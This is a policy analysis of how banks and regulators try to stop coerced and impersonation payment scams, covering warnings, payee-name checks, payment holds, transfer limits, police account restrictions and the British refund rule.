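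Fake police cases in Tokyo fell by 35% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, to 709, and losses fell by 28%, to ¥8.5 billion. Bystanders can't explain much of this drop, since they stopped fewer frauds overall. Better public awareness might be part of the explanation. Hyogo Prefectural Police's *令和７年中における特殊詐欺等の情勢について* reports that more people saw through scams by themselves in 2025, even as completed frauds and online-banking losses rose sharply.

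Friends and relatives can sometimes notice a fraud because the victim misses work, stops answering messages, takes calls behind a closed door or suddenly asks to borrow money. These signs take hours or days to appear, so they are more useful against a long digital arrest than against a 40-minute fake kidnapping. If Helen is alone and pays from her phone within the hour, there may be no bystander, and the only warning she sees before the money goes will be on the screen.

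## Do payment warnings and payee-name checks work?

When Helen enters £5,000 and a new payee in her app, her bank has only moments to decide whether to show her a warning. Its software turns her payment history and anything the bank knows about the receiving account into a risk score. One British firm told Frontier Economics that it runs 33 AI models, combines their results to assess each payment, and picks out cases for staff to discuss with customers. Other firms buy scores from outside companies, some of which analyse how the customer handles her phone.

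The bank's response depends on the payment's risk score. A low-risk payment goes through without a warning. As the score rises, the customer may see a general warning, then a warning about a particular scam, then questions. For the riskiest payments, a member of staff calls the customer. Warnings cost almost nothing to show, but calls take up staff time, so banks have to ration them.

Banks also have reason to consider the size of a payment. A £5,000 payment with a 1% chance of being a scam has an expected loss of £50, compared with 50p for a £50 payment with the same risk. One firm described its prevention of single, low-value scam payments as "almost non-existent". Some firms told Frontier Economics that after they tightened controls on large payments, criminals had victims send several small ones instead.

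Matching the warning to the scam is hard because the bank has to guess which scam is under way. It can ask the customer what the payment is for, but if the scammer has told them to say "building work", they will see a warning about dishonest builders.

### How many genuine payments does a bank interrupt for each scam?

Scams are such a small share of payments that even a fairly accurate system for detecting them will mostly interrupt honest customers. Frontier Economics estimates that British victims made about 34,700 scam payments a month over Faster Payments, the country's main instant-payment system, in the year from October 2024. Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, reports 414 million payments of all kinds for February 2025 in *Payment Statistics February 2026* (2026). Its *Quarterly Statistical Report 2025 Q3* (2026) gives over 1.4 billion for July to September 2025, or roughly 470 million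 a month. If a typical month had 450 million payments, about one in 13,000 was a scam.

Frontier Economics puts the rate slightly higher, at 90 per million, or one in 11,000, perhaps because it left out standing orders and other scheduled payments. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) gives a similar rate for Ireland, about one in 10,000 transactions, although this covers all types of payment fraud.

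The number of genuine payments a bank interrupts for each scam it catches is:

(false-alarm rate × genuine payments) ÷ (detection rate × scam payments)

Suppose banks flag half of all scam payments and wrongly flag 1% of genuine ones. Each month they would catch 17,350 scam payments and interrupt about 4.5 million genuine ones, or 259 for every scam caught. The table gives the results for other rates.

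| False-alarm rate | Genuine payments interrupted per scam caught, if banks detect 50% | If banks detect 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26 | 16 |
| 1% | 259 | 162 |
| 5% | 1,297 | 810 |

These rates are assumptions, because firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable data on false alarms. One large bank said it now detects 53% of scams by value, but that figure means little without a false-alarm rate, since a bank could detect 100% by flagging every payment.

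Reducing false alarms matters more than catching a few more scams. Raising detection from 50% to 80% cuts the number of false alarms per scam caught by about a third, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts it by nine-tenths. Even at 0.1%, British banks would interrupt 450,000 genuine payments a month. Calling each of those customers for ten minutes would take 75,000 hours, which would require about 500 full-time staff, compared with 5,000 at a 1% rate.

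The true ratios are probably lower, because the 34,700 figure excludes scam payments that banks stopped and those that victims never reported. If banks stop half of all attempts and victims report half of the rest, there are four times as many scam payments to catch, and the ratio of 259 falls to about 65.

Banks can also improve the odds by checking only riskier payments. NAB, a large Australian bank, checks for scams when a customer enters a payee for the first time, according to iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments*. If all scam payments but only a tenth of genuine ones went to new payees, checking only payments to new payees would reduce the 259 to 26.

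Banks may not be interrupting too many payments. One British firm roughly tripled its weekly alerts in 2025 and said the value of fraud it prevented nearly tripled too. If so, the extra alerts prevented almost as much fraud per alert as the old ones, and the firm had previously been flagging too few payments. But these are the firm's own figures, and some of the increase could come from a rise in attempted fraud.

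### Experiments with simulated payments

In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested several kinds of warning in a simulated banking app. The body that sets Britain's open-banking standards paid for the study. Each participant considered three payments: one for a new kitchen, one for a laptop from a seller on Facebook Marketplace, and one for overdue tax. One of the three was a scam, and the email or other evidence that came with it contained clues.

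Participants earned money by making genuine payments and lost money by paying the scammer or cancelling a genuine payment. But the stakes were tiny, because £1,000 in the game was worth £1 in real life. Falling for the fake tax demand therefore cost at most about £1.35, according to Open Banking's preliminary report, *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021).

The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the app. Some versions added text about how much money the customer could lose. Some had prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or ringing the bank. The "risk-based" versions collected more information about the payment and showed warnings mainly when the payment looked suspicious. The figures below come from the preliminary results for 8,606 people, and the main findings were the same in the final sample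 of 8,958.

| Version of the app | Paid the scammer | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard + loss text | 18% | 51% |
| Standard + buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard + loss text + buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based + loss text | 23% | 67% |
| Risk-based + buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based + loss text + buttons | 6% | 49% |

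The buttons made far more difference than the wording. Targeting the warnings didn't by itself reduce fraud, but people completed more genuine payments, probably because they saw fewer needless warnings. Akesson and colleagues suggest that customers may need a reminder that they can cancel, and an easy way to do it, more than they need further information about fraud.

This would help someone like Moses Harmon, who already had doubts when he reached the bank. It would help Helen less, because she knows she can cancel but is afraid to.

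The fake tax demand was the closest of the three scams to coercive fraud. The loss text had no effect on it, and the researchers suggest that participants may have feared legal trouble more than losing money. The risk-based version with buttons cut the share who paid from 17% to 3%. But the demand came by email, with nobody on the phone telling participants to ignore the buttons.

The loss text stopped working when the scam was the third payment, which suggests that people had already begun to ignore it, but the buttons kept their effect. Real customers make hundreds of payments, so they have many more chances to get used to a warning. The PSR, Britain's payments regulator, has suggested that fewer, better-targeted warnings could help.

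All these results probably overstate how well warnings work in real life. The researchers told participants that some payments might not be legitimate, and one in three was a scam, compared with roughly one in 13,000 real payments. Also, only 56% of the 15,888 people recruited completed all three tasks, and those who did may have been more patient readers than the average customer.

In a live system, warnings could lead customers to abandon many genuine payments. Compared with standard warnings, the best version stopped an extra 18 of every 100 scam payments, but also an extra 7 of every 100 genuine ones. If a bank flagged 259 genuine payments for every scam and customers reacted the same way, they would abandon about 100 extra genuine payments for each extra scam stopped. This estimate is probably too high, because the participants were primed to be suspicious and real customers could make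 the payment later.

But people didn't seem to resent the extra steps. In the preliminary results, 72% of those who used the risk-based version with both additions said they would prefer it to their own bank's app, compared with 68% for the standard version. Payments didn't take longer, either.

An Irish trial should give better evidence on whether matching a warning to the scam helps. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) describes a plan to randomly assign 3,000 people to one of four simulated payment journeys. One group would see general fraud tips, another would see tips about the specific scam, a third would see a visual warning, and the fourth would see nothing extra. The trial's registry entry, last updated in January 2025, gives no results. This trial will also be limited because participants' own savings are not at risk.

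### When live customers abandon a payment

NAB (2023) reported that customers who received a prompt in its app abandoned 12% of payments over 15 weeks in 2023. The bank said it had "intervened" in payments worth A$270 million, but customers went ahead with most of them, abandoning about A$290,000 a day, or roughly A$30 million over the period.

That A$30 million may overstate the fraud prevented, because customers might abandon a payment for other reasons. iTnews reports that the prompts also catch customers' own mistakes, so some people may have noticed a wrong account number. Others may have changed their minds about a genuine purchase. A real victim may abandon the payment, ring the scammer for advice, and then send the money in smaller amounts or from another bank.

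Because scams are rare, they could be a small minority of abandoned payments. Suppose NAB sent 1,000 prompts and customers abandoned 120 payments. If one prompt in 260 concerned a scam, as in the British example with 1% false alarms, about four of the 1,000 would involve scams. Even if all four victims stopped, they would account for only 3% of the abandoned payments. If the prompts were ten times better targeted, scams could make up as much as 31%.

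NAB's later totals are also hard to interpret. According to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments*, customers abandoned A$26 million of payments in December 2024, the highest monthly figure that year. They abandoned A$22.5 million in November, and NAB later gave a total of more than A$195 million for October to March. October's figure was no higher than December's, so January to March must have averaged at least A$40 million a month. That jump could reflect more scams, more alerts or a change in how the bank counted. NAB does report this total separately from the A$48 million it says it stopped or recovered over the same six months.

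NAB could learn much more by checking how many customers paid the same person within a month and asking a random sample of the rest why they had stopped. Better still, it could run a randomised trial of its warnings.

A live experiment needs far fewer payments if the bank tests only those it flags. Akesson and colleagues argue that such experiments are difficult because scams are rare and often go unreported, so a trial might need many millions of payments. That is true if the bank includes every payment, since each group would need about 5.2 million to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in losses from a rate of one scam in 13,000. If the bank includes only flagged payments, and one in 260 is a scam, each group needs about 104,000. A bank handling a tenth of British payments would flag some 450,000 a month at a 1% false-alarm rate.

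Unreported scams and customers who make several payments would increase these numbers, but a large bank should still be able to run such a trial within a few months. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they already test different warnings by scam type and amount. Publishing those results would probably be more useful than another total of abandoned payments.

### What can a payee-name check catch?

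In a payee-name check, the customer's bank sends the payee name she typed and the account details to the receiving bank, which replies that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match the one on the account. If it nearly matches, her bank may show her the correct name. She can then fix a mistake, cancel or pay anyway.

Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, started with the largest banks and now covers around 99% of Faster Payments. It was meant to reduce accidental payments to the wrong account and scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient. If a criminal hacks a builder's email and sends Helen an invoice with new bank details, she will type the builder's name and find that the account belongs to someone else.

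The check is much weaker when the victim doesn't know who should own the account. Helen's caller can give her the mule's real name. She types it, the app shows a match, and she may feel a little more confident that the payment will reach the man she believes is holding Anna. A blackmail victim and someone who buys a non-existent laptop from a seller using a real account are in the same position.

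Fake police and "safe account" scams fall in between. If a caller says the bank has opened a new account in the customer's name, the check should expose the lie by showing that the name doesn't match. Karen Battista exposed the same lie for the widow in Scarsdale, but she could also explain what the name on the account meant. If a customer is alone with her phone, the "fraud department" may have already told her to expect a mismatch and ignore it because the new account hasn't been registered yet.

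A bank can act on a name mismatch even if the customer clicks past the warning. If she enters her own name as the payee for a supposedly new account and it doesn't match, that is a strong sign of a safe-account scam. The bank could add the mismatch to the payment's risk score and refuse the payment or ring her.

#### Have name checks reduced fraud?

British loss figures don't establish whether payee-name checks work. Frontier Economics found that losses to invoice scams, which the checks ought to catch, have generally fallen since April 2023. But so have losses to romance scams, where victims usually pay the person they mean to pay. Other controls also improved during this period, so we can't attribute the whole fall in invoice-scam losses to name checks.

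The second Open Banking experiment tested where the name check should appear when customers start a bank payment from an app outside their banking app. In preliminary results from 1,478 people, 20% paid the scammer when both the name check and the fraud warning appeared in the banking app. This rose to 26% when the name check appeared in the outside app and the warning in the banking app. Moving both to the outside app made no significant difference. Splitting the two may therefore be a mistake. Because every group saw a name check, the experiment can't show how much fraud the check prevents.

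Euro-area banks have had to offer Verification of Payee, the EU equivalent, since October 2025. Ireland's total payment fraud rose by 27% in 2025, to €179 million, but this is almost no evidence of whether the check works, because it was compulsory for less than three months of that year and the total includes frauds it was never meant to stop.

Dutch and Australian banks offer similar checks. Because countries introduced them at different times, researchers could test them fairly well by seeing whether invoice scams fell more than romance and purchase scams after each launch. If all three fell by similar amounts, something else was probably responsible. Researchers would also need to find out whether criminals had started giving victims the mule's real name, in which case an early fall might not last.

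### Does a frightened victim read the warning?

Many people don't read payment warnings even when they are calm. In a survey reported by The Paypers, only 33% of British adults said they read fraud warnings before paying. Tunic Pay, the company behind the survey, sells fraud prevention, so it has an interest in showing that banks' existing warnings fail. People's answers about routine payments are also a poor guide to what they would do during a fake kidnapping.

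Victims in a hurry may be even less likely to read carefully. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that urgency was the cue most strongly linked to paying a fake employer. It recommends randomised trials of warnings designed to reduce that pressure. British firms told Frontier Economics that some victims ignore warnings or refuse to believe them, and that staff may need several calls, sometimes lasting hours, to change a customer's mind. Some customers still don't accept that they are being scammed.

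None of the payment experiments above put participants under threat or played them a cloned voice. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) came closer by testing spoken warnings during simulated scam calls, but it measured only whether people pressed a key when the caller asked, not whether they would hand over anything valuable. The 4% result from the best simulated app therefore shouldn't be used to predict how many people in Helen's position would pay.

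Banks could study warnings without frightening anyone by looking back at confirmed scams and comparing how often victims of impersonation scams and purchase scams paid after seeing a warning. The comparison would be misleading unless it included victims who stopped after the warning. Banks could also record whether victims mentioned hearing a relative's voice, although they usually couldn't tell whether the voice was a clone.

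A warning might work better if it gave the victim something specific to check. "We are not calling you" is much harder to explain away than a general reminder that scams exist. One British bank added a notice to its app showing whether the bank was really on the phone to the customer, and also introduced new rules for detecting bank impersonation. Reports of these scams at that bank have since fallen by more than 70%. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since British cases of police and bank impersonation fell by 43% between 2023 and 2025. The bank also didn't separate the effect of the notice from that of the new rules.

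Helen's caller doesn't claim to be from her bank, so that notice wouldn't help her. A better warning might read, "Has someone told you not to hang up? Ring your relative from another phone." This tells her how to find out whether Anna is safe without having to decide whether the voice was real.

A payment screen has an advantage over a teller because the caller can't hear it. A bank could add a button marked "I can't talk safely", which would hold the payment and alert staff without Helen having to speak. It would work like the note Harmon wrote on his withdrawal slip. The button would fail if the caller had persuaded her to share her screen, and the bank would have to avoid ringing her while he was listening. Some people would also press it by mistake. But the bank could test it cheaply on flagged payments, and it would at least give a frightened customer an option other than paying or defying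 the caller.

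## Do delays, limits and account locks work?

Holding Helen's payment helps only if something changes before her bank releases it. Her fear may ease enough for her to find the man's story odd, Anna may ring home, or the police may reach Helen's door. If the money has already left, the receiving bank may freeze it before the mule moves it on.

We can be least sure that a delay will ease the victim's fear. The time-pressure experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that a delay should help people resist threats, but perhaps not while the caller is still talking to them.

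The other possibilities don't depend on Helen's state of mind. In a fake kidnapping, a delay also gives Anna time to get in touch, which would expose the caller's lie. If there were a 15% chance of her doing so in any hour, she would expose it during a one-hour hold 15% of the time, a five-hour hold 56% of the time and a 24-hour hold 98% of the time.

A delay that stops a fake kidnapper could do little against fake police, because no relative can disprove their story just by coming home. At an illustrative 1% chance of discovery per hour, a 24-hour hold would expose 21% of these scams and a four-day hold 62%. Meanwhile, the caller can coach the victim on the bank's questions or send her out for cash. When a caller can keep the victim isolated, the delay has to give someone else, such as a bank employee or a real police officer, time to act.

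### Can the victim lift the limit during the call?

Many banking apps let customers set a transfer limit and change it in seconds. A limit may protect a customer from a thief who has her phone but can't pass the app's identity check. It doesn't protect her from a caller who tells her to raise the limit, because she will pass the check with her own face or fingerprint.

If a higher limit takes effect only the next day, a victim who follows every instruction still can't send the full amount that day. The caller must then keep her isolated overnight, settle for less or find another route. A bank can make the delay less of a nuisance by letting customers lower a limit at once and making them wait only to raise it. The wait also has to cover every exception, such as approving a new payee in advance, because the caller will ask for any exception that works immediately.

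The table compares the main designs.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | Can the victim lift it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's night-time limit | Transfers between individuals above R$1,000 | 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. by default | No, a higher limit takes at least a day |
| Singapore's money locks | Customer locks savings in advance | Until the customer unlocks them | Not from home |
| Britain's payment holds | Bank suspects fraud | Up to four business days | No, but her answers may persuade the bank |
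| India's one-hour wait (dropped) | Transfers of ₹10,000 or more | One hour | Yes, by exempting the payment or payee |
| India's trusted-person approval (draft) | Transfers above a limit the customer chose | Up to an hour, then cancelled | Only if the trusted person approves |
| South Korea's cash-machine delay | ₩1 million or more arrives in an account | 30 minutes | No, it applies to the recipient |
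| Singapore's restriction orders | Police think a victim will keep paying | 30 days, renewable five times | No, the police decide |

### Brazil's night-time limit and Singapore's money locks

In 2021 criminals in Brazil were kidnapping people and forcing them to send money over Pix, the central bank's instant-payment system. That October the central bank capped night-time transfers between individuals at R$1,000 by default. If a customer asks for a higher limit, the bank must wait at least 24 hours before applying it. A lower limit applies at once. Customers can also register particular recipients for larger transfers, again after a day's wait.

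Because these kidnappings were real, the limit could lead a kidnapper to hold someone until morning, when it rises. The rule protects people mainly by making a quick night-time kidnapping less profitable, and only if criminals know that their victims can't lift the limit. Helen's caller has no hostage, so the limit wouldn't create that risk in her case, but he rang at ten in the morning, when a night-time limit wouldn't have stopped him.

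Brazil's night-time limit on Pix transfers took effect across the country at once in October 2021, so a fall in kidnappings afterwards wouldn't show that it worked. Researchers could learn more by comparing forced transfers at night with those during the day, before and after the change. A fall at night with no rise during the day would be good evidence that the limit worked. If daytime cases rose by as much as night-time cases fell, the criminals had just switched to the daytime.

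Singapore's big banks offer a money lock, which lets a customer set aside part of her savings so that nobody can transfer it digitally. To unlock the money, she usually has to go to a branch or, at some banks, a cash machine. The branch is safer against coercive fraud because a teller can see that she is frightened, whereas at a cash machine a fraudster on the phone can talk her through unlocking the money. The lock protects only customers who set it up beforehand, and only the amount they chose.

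Singapore also has a "kill switch" that lets customers block transactions, according to Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards*. Like the cancel buttons in the simulated banking app, it mainly helps customers who already have doubts.

### How long can a British bank hold a payment?

A British bank normally has until the end of the next business day to complete a payment. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer brought about the payment through fraud or dishonesty. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the bank must form that suspicion by the normal deadline and need the extra time to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party.

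The bank can then hold the payment for up to three more days (Financial Institutions News, *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October*, 2024). The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, describes the maximum as four business days in total. If Helen ordered her payment on a Monday, the bank could hold it until the end of Friday. If she ordered it on a Thursday, the bank could hold it until the following Wednesday.

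The minister who announced the plan said it would give banks and the police time to reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell", according to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time*. Helen can't click past the hold, but the delay must last no longer than necessary, so staff may release the money early if she convinces them it is for a kitchen. Staff will do better to check with someone the caller can't coach, such as the receiving bank.

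The wording probably covers a fake kidnapping, since the caller is lying about holding Anna. It is less clear whether it covers blackmail with real pictures. The blackmailer is arguably dishonest, but the victim knows whom he is paying and why.

The FCA says the law does not oblige banks to use their power to delay payments. Banks don't seem to publish how many payments they hold, how many of those turn out to be genuine or how many customers complain. The effect of the holds is also hard to isolate because the mandatory repayment rules took effect three weeks earlier. Both could have contributed to the £73 million annual fall in APP scams that Frontier Economics estimated.

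A bank could use its own records to measure the effect of holding payments. If it holds payments with a risk score above 90, for example, it could compare customers whose payments scored 91 with customers whose payments scored 89. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the hold. Because victims may send the money another way when a payment is held, the bank would need to count everything both groups lost over the following week, including cash and gift cards.

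### India's plan for a one-hour wait

In December 2025, India's Supreme Court put the Central Bureau of Investigation, the national detective agency, in charge of investigating "digital arrest" scams. Victims can also call 1930, a national helpline that alerts banks so they can try to hold the money. But someone who believes she is under arrest won't call until the scam is over.

In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India suggested slowing down payments. Its paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) shows that Indians reported 260,000 digital payment frauds in 2021 and 2.8 million in 2025. Losses rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion over the same period, although they barely changed in 2025.

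The bank's main proposal was a one-hour wait on transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more to individuals and small firms. The sender could cancel during that hour. If the payment looked unusual, the sender's bank could explain its suspicions and ask for confirmation. Recurring payments and payments to merchants would be exempt.

Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported frauds and 98.5% of the money lost, but those figures were collected when criminals had no reason to stay below the threshold. The average fraud in 2025 cost about ₹82,000, which a victim could send in nine payments of just under ₹10,000. Victims of a digital arrest may be on a call for days, which gives them enough time to do this. A daily limit on the total sent to new payees would be much harder to avoid. Singapore's major banks have used a similar idea since October 2025, holding or rejecting transfers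 that would rapidly drain more than half of a large balance.

The Reserve Bank acknowledged another weakness in the one-hour wait. Customers could exempt an urgent payment or a particular payee, and a scammer could tell them to do so. Even without an exemption, a scammer could keep a victim on the phone until the hour had passed. Deborah Del Mastro's caller kept her on the phone for five and a half hours.

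By November the Reserve Bank of India had dropped the compulsory wait, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The new draft would let any customer name a trusted adult who must approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. If that person didn't approve within an hour, the customer's bank would cancel the transfer.

The draft should resist coercion better than the April plan, even though it doesn't lengthen the wait. If nobody acts, a payment fails under the draft, whereas it usually went through under the April plan. The caller therefore has to deceive a second person, who in a fake kidnapping might be the supposed hostage.

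The April paper also proposed making customers wait 24 hours to replace the trusted person or opt out. The final rules need a similar wait, and it should also apply to raising the limit. Otherwise the caller can have the victim remove the protection and then pay.

The scheme has two large gaps. It is voluntary, although in April the Reserve Bank had considered making it compulsory for disabled people and everyone aged 70 or over. It also excludes transfers over UPI, the instant-payment system Indians use for most everyday digital payments. A caller could avoid the trusted person by telling the victim to pay by UPI, up to its limits.

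The draft also includes a one-tap "Stop Switch" that blocks all new payments by the customer, according to Mithun MK's *RBI draft* (2026). Customers could also set their own limits for each payment, payee or day, or turn a payment channel off at certain hours. To undo the switch, the customer must pass an identity check at least as strong as the one used to turn it on, and the bank may add a cooling period. Only the cooling period helps against coercion, so it would be better to require it. Most of these rules would start in July 2027, so there are no results yet.

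Sweden's banking association took a looser approach in May 2024. According to the Reserve Bank, the package included cooling-off periods, extra confirmation for new payees and limits on unusually large payments, but each bank designed its own version. These differences make the rules harder for criminals to learn, and researchers could compare banks that chose long waits with those that chose short ones.

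### Can a delay catch the money after it leaves?

South Korea delays the recipient's cash withdrawal instead of the victim's transfer. When a transfer of ₩1 million or more arrives in an account, nobody can take the money out at a cash machine for 30 minutes. Regulators started in 2012 with a ten-minute delay on transfers of ₩3 million or more, then lengthened the delay and lowered the threshold in 2015.

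The victim can't lift this 30-minute delay on cash withdrawals, because it applies to the recipient's account, and most honest recipients can easily wait that long. But someone has to notice the fraud within those 30 minutes, and the victim may still be on the phone with the criminal, so the delay depends heavily on the receiving bank's software to detect the fraud. Criminals can also get around the delay by asking for several payments below ₩1 million, moving the money online or sending a courier to collect cash. Korean police later recorded a steep rise in cash handovers, but other controls on bank accounts had also tightened, so the delay may not have been the main cause.

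Brazil introduced a refund mechanism for Pix payments in November 2021. Victims have 80 days to report a fraud to their bank, which asks the recipient's bank to block the money while the banks investigate. Blackmail and other coerced payments qualify even if nobody deceived the victim. Victims got little back under the original system because it could reach only the first account that received the money, which criminals had usually emptied by then. A newer version, compulsory for banks since February 2026, follows the money through later accounts.

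Singapore's figures suggest that quick freezing can catch a good deal of the money lost to scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports S$410.6 million in scam losses in the first half of 2026 and S$97.7 million "recovered", equal to 24% of the losses. The police use "recovered" for money they have frozen in the accounts of scammers and mules, not money they have returned to victims.

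Indian banks may soon be able to hold fraud-linked amounts immediately, and customers would have 20 days to explain the transactions, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). Holding only the suspicious amount is much fairer than freezing the whole account, because a shopkeeper who unknowingly sold a phone to a scammer could still pay her staff.

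The Reserve Bank has also suggested capping the amount an account can receive in a year, perhaps at ₹2.5 million, unless the customer shows a genuine need for more. This could make mule accounts less useful without slowing ordinary payments. But at the average loss of ₹82,000, an account could still receive money from 30 victims before reaching the cap, so banks would need to spot most mule accounts much sooner.

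### Japan's proposed limits at cash machines

Japanese police are considering a rule that would set low limits on older people's withdrawals and transfers at cash machines. At the end of May 2026 they were still studying how fraud victims use the machines, according to the Cabinet Secretariat, so there are no results yet.

The rule would suit refund fraud well, because victims often pay at a cash machine. It could also greatly slow large thefts. With an illustrative limit of ¥300,000 a day, a victim would need 37 days to send ¥11.1 million, the average loss per completed fraud in Tokyo in the first half of 2026.

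But most of the money lost in Tokyo already leaves through online banking or in cryptocurrency, which the limit wouldn't affect. The limit also wouldn't apply to younger victims. Japan's financial regulator has separately asked banks to check more carefully when customers sign up for online banking or raise their online limits. These checks could matter more than the limit, since a caller can tell someone who has never banked online to sign up.

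Japan has also arranged for banks to alert the police quickly when their monitoring suggests that a customer is being defrauded. By the end of May 2026, all 47 prefectural police forces had such agreements, covering 938 financial institutions. In 39 prefectures, police also tell banks about accounts that criminals have used, and the banks look for other customers who have paid into them. A victim who is still sending money to a fake police officer every few days might get a visit from a real officer after the first payment, even if she hasn't reported anything.

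### When police lock a victim's account

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 goes further than any of these measures. Since July 2025, it has let police order banks to restrict a person's accounts even if that person insists there is no scam. An order can block several services, including transfers, cash machine use, credit and withdrawals at a bank counter (The Star, *Tough love to protect scam victims*, 2024).

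Police in Singapore can order a freeze on a victim's bank account only if they think the victim is likely to send a scammer money, hand over cash or borrow for the scammer's benefit. They consider whether the victim has already paid and is still in contact with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* says that orders are a last resort. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months.

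Police have rarely used the power. By 15 February 2026, they had issued 12 orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. Police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay, and two had expired after six months, when they could no longer be renewed. The ministry doesn't say whether those two people started paying again. Even if they did, the orders may have given their families time to help.

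The 12 orders can't have had much effect on national losses. The Standard mentions a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover. If each order saved that much, the total would be S$4.8 million. The police estimate that their interventions with victims prevented at least S$127.1 million of losses in the first half of 2026. That figure is their own, but it suggests that they prevent most of these losses without an order.

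Orders suit romance scams and long fake police scams better than fake kidnappings, which will usually be over before an officer can assess the case. Losses to scammers posing as government officials fell by 32% in a year, to S$90.8 million in the first half of 2026, but police still see victims handing over cash, gold and luxury watches. An order can't stop victims from giving away valuables they already own, though it can stop them from withdrawing cash to buy more.

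### Who may stop an adult from spending her own money?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, you may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. A short hold on Helen's payment fits this argument well because she wants to save her daughter, and paying the man won't do that.

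Mill added that if the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, you should warn the man and let him decide. This is a stronger objection to Singapore's orders, because police can be wrong and the people concerned have typically heard the warning and rejected it. Supporters of the orders can reply that the scammer is still deceiving these people, so their refusal isn't a free choice. But an official could say much the same about a widow who gives her savings to a strange church or a much younger boyfriend. The evidence that the recipient is a criminal therefore needs to be strong, and someone independent should check it.

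People in Singapore can appeal a restriction order, but the order stays in force meanwhile and the Commissioner of Police makes the final decision, according to Rahmat Lim's *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*. Keeping the order in force makes sense, because otherwise scammers would tell victims to appeal. But the review is weak because the head of the police is reviewing a police decision. A judge could hear the appeal within a few days while the money stays safe.

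People under an order can ask the police for access to their money. Ten of the 12 asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. The ministry says it handles such requests quickly. Still, having to ask the police for grocery money for six months is a serious intrusion. A less restrictive order could let regular bill payments continue and allow a modest weekly sum, but banks said this would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make it a priority.

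The Reserve Bank of India points out that a trusted person there would have no legal claim to the money but could still affect whether a payment goes through. That is far more power than an American trusted contact has. A controlling son could block his mother's payments, including the deposit on a flat where she could live without him. She should be able to replace him after a day's wait, without his consent.

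#### What does a wrongful hold cost?

Holding payments will delay and perhaps annoy most of the genuine customers affected, but it will seriously harm a few. A mother whose son really is in a foreign hospital will look just like Helen to her bank, because she is frightened, in a hurry and paying a large sum to someone new. British banks are liable for interest and charges that a customer incurs because of a hold, but this won't undo the harm if her son is treated late.

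We can estimate roughly how accurately a bank needs to flag scams for holding payments to be worthwhile. Suppose that holding £5,000 payments stops half of the scams among them and costs each genuine customer £20 in time and trouble. The benefits exceed the costs if at least one held payment in 126 is a scam. If one genuine customer in 1,000 also loses £20,000, for instance because a house purchase falls through, the average cost doubles to £40, and the bank needs one scam in about 64. A bank that flags 259 genuine payments for every scam should therefore hold only the most suspicious payments and show a warning on the rest.

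A bank could also give people in real emergencies a faster route that a scammer can't easily use. It could look up the hospital's number itself, confirm that the son is a patient and pay the hospital directly. In Helen's case, staff could ring Anna. Both checks could take minutes, and neither requires the customer to prove that she is thinking clearly.

Giving customers more locks and limits may also shift the blame for fraud onto them. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that banks must remain responsible for preventing fraud and compensating victims, whatever controls customers have. Otherwise a bank could refuse to repay Helen because she never switched on a lock, or switched one off when the caller told her to.

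## Does making banks repay victims reduce fraud?

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay most victims of APP scams, even if the firms did nothing wrong. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) wanted firms to treat victims more consistently and to have a stronger financial reason to stop scams. The rule's effect on fraud depends on whether refunds cost firms enough to change what they do, and whether criminals can move to payments the rule doesn't cover.

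### What does the British rule require?

The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. It applies to Faster Payments between British accounts. The Bank of England has a similar rule for CHAPS, which people use mainly for very large transfers.

When a customer reports a scam, her bank has two hours to tell the receiving firm and normally five business days to repay her. The bank can pause the five-day limit to ask for more information, but it must close the claim within 35 business days. Frontier Economics found that in the first year firms closed 78% of claims within five days and 97% within 35.

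The two firms split the cost equally. If Helen's bank accepts her claim for the £5,000 transfer, it can deduct an excess of up to £100, and it and the mule's bank then pay £2,450 each. Neither has to repay the £3,000 she withdrew in cash. The rule also leaves out:

- any part of a claim above £85,000
- claims made more than 13 months after the last payment
- payments abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges or between two accounts at the same firm
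- payments to another account that the customer controls
- disputes with a genuine seller over poor or undelivered goods
- payments for an unlawful purpose

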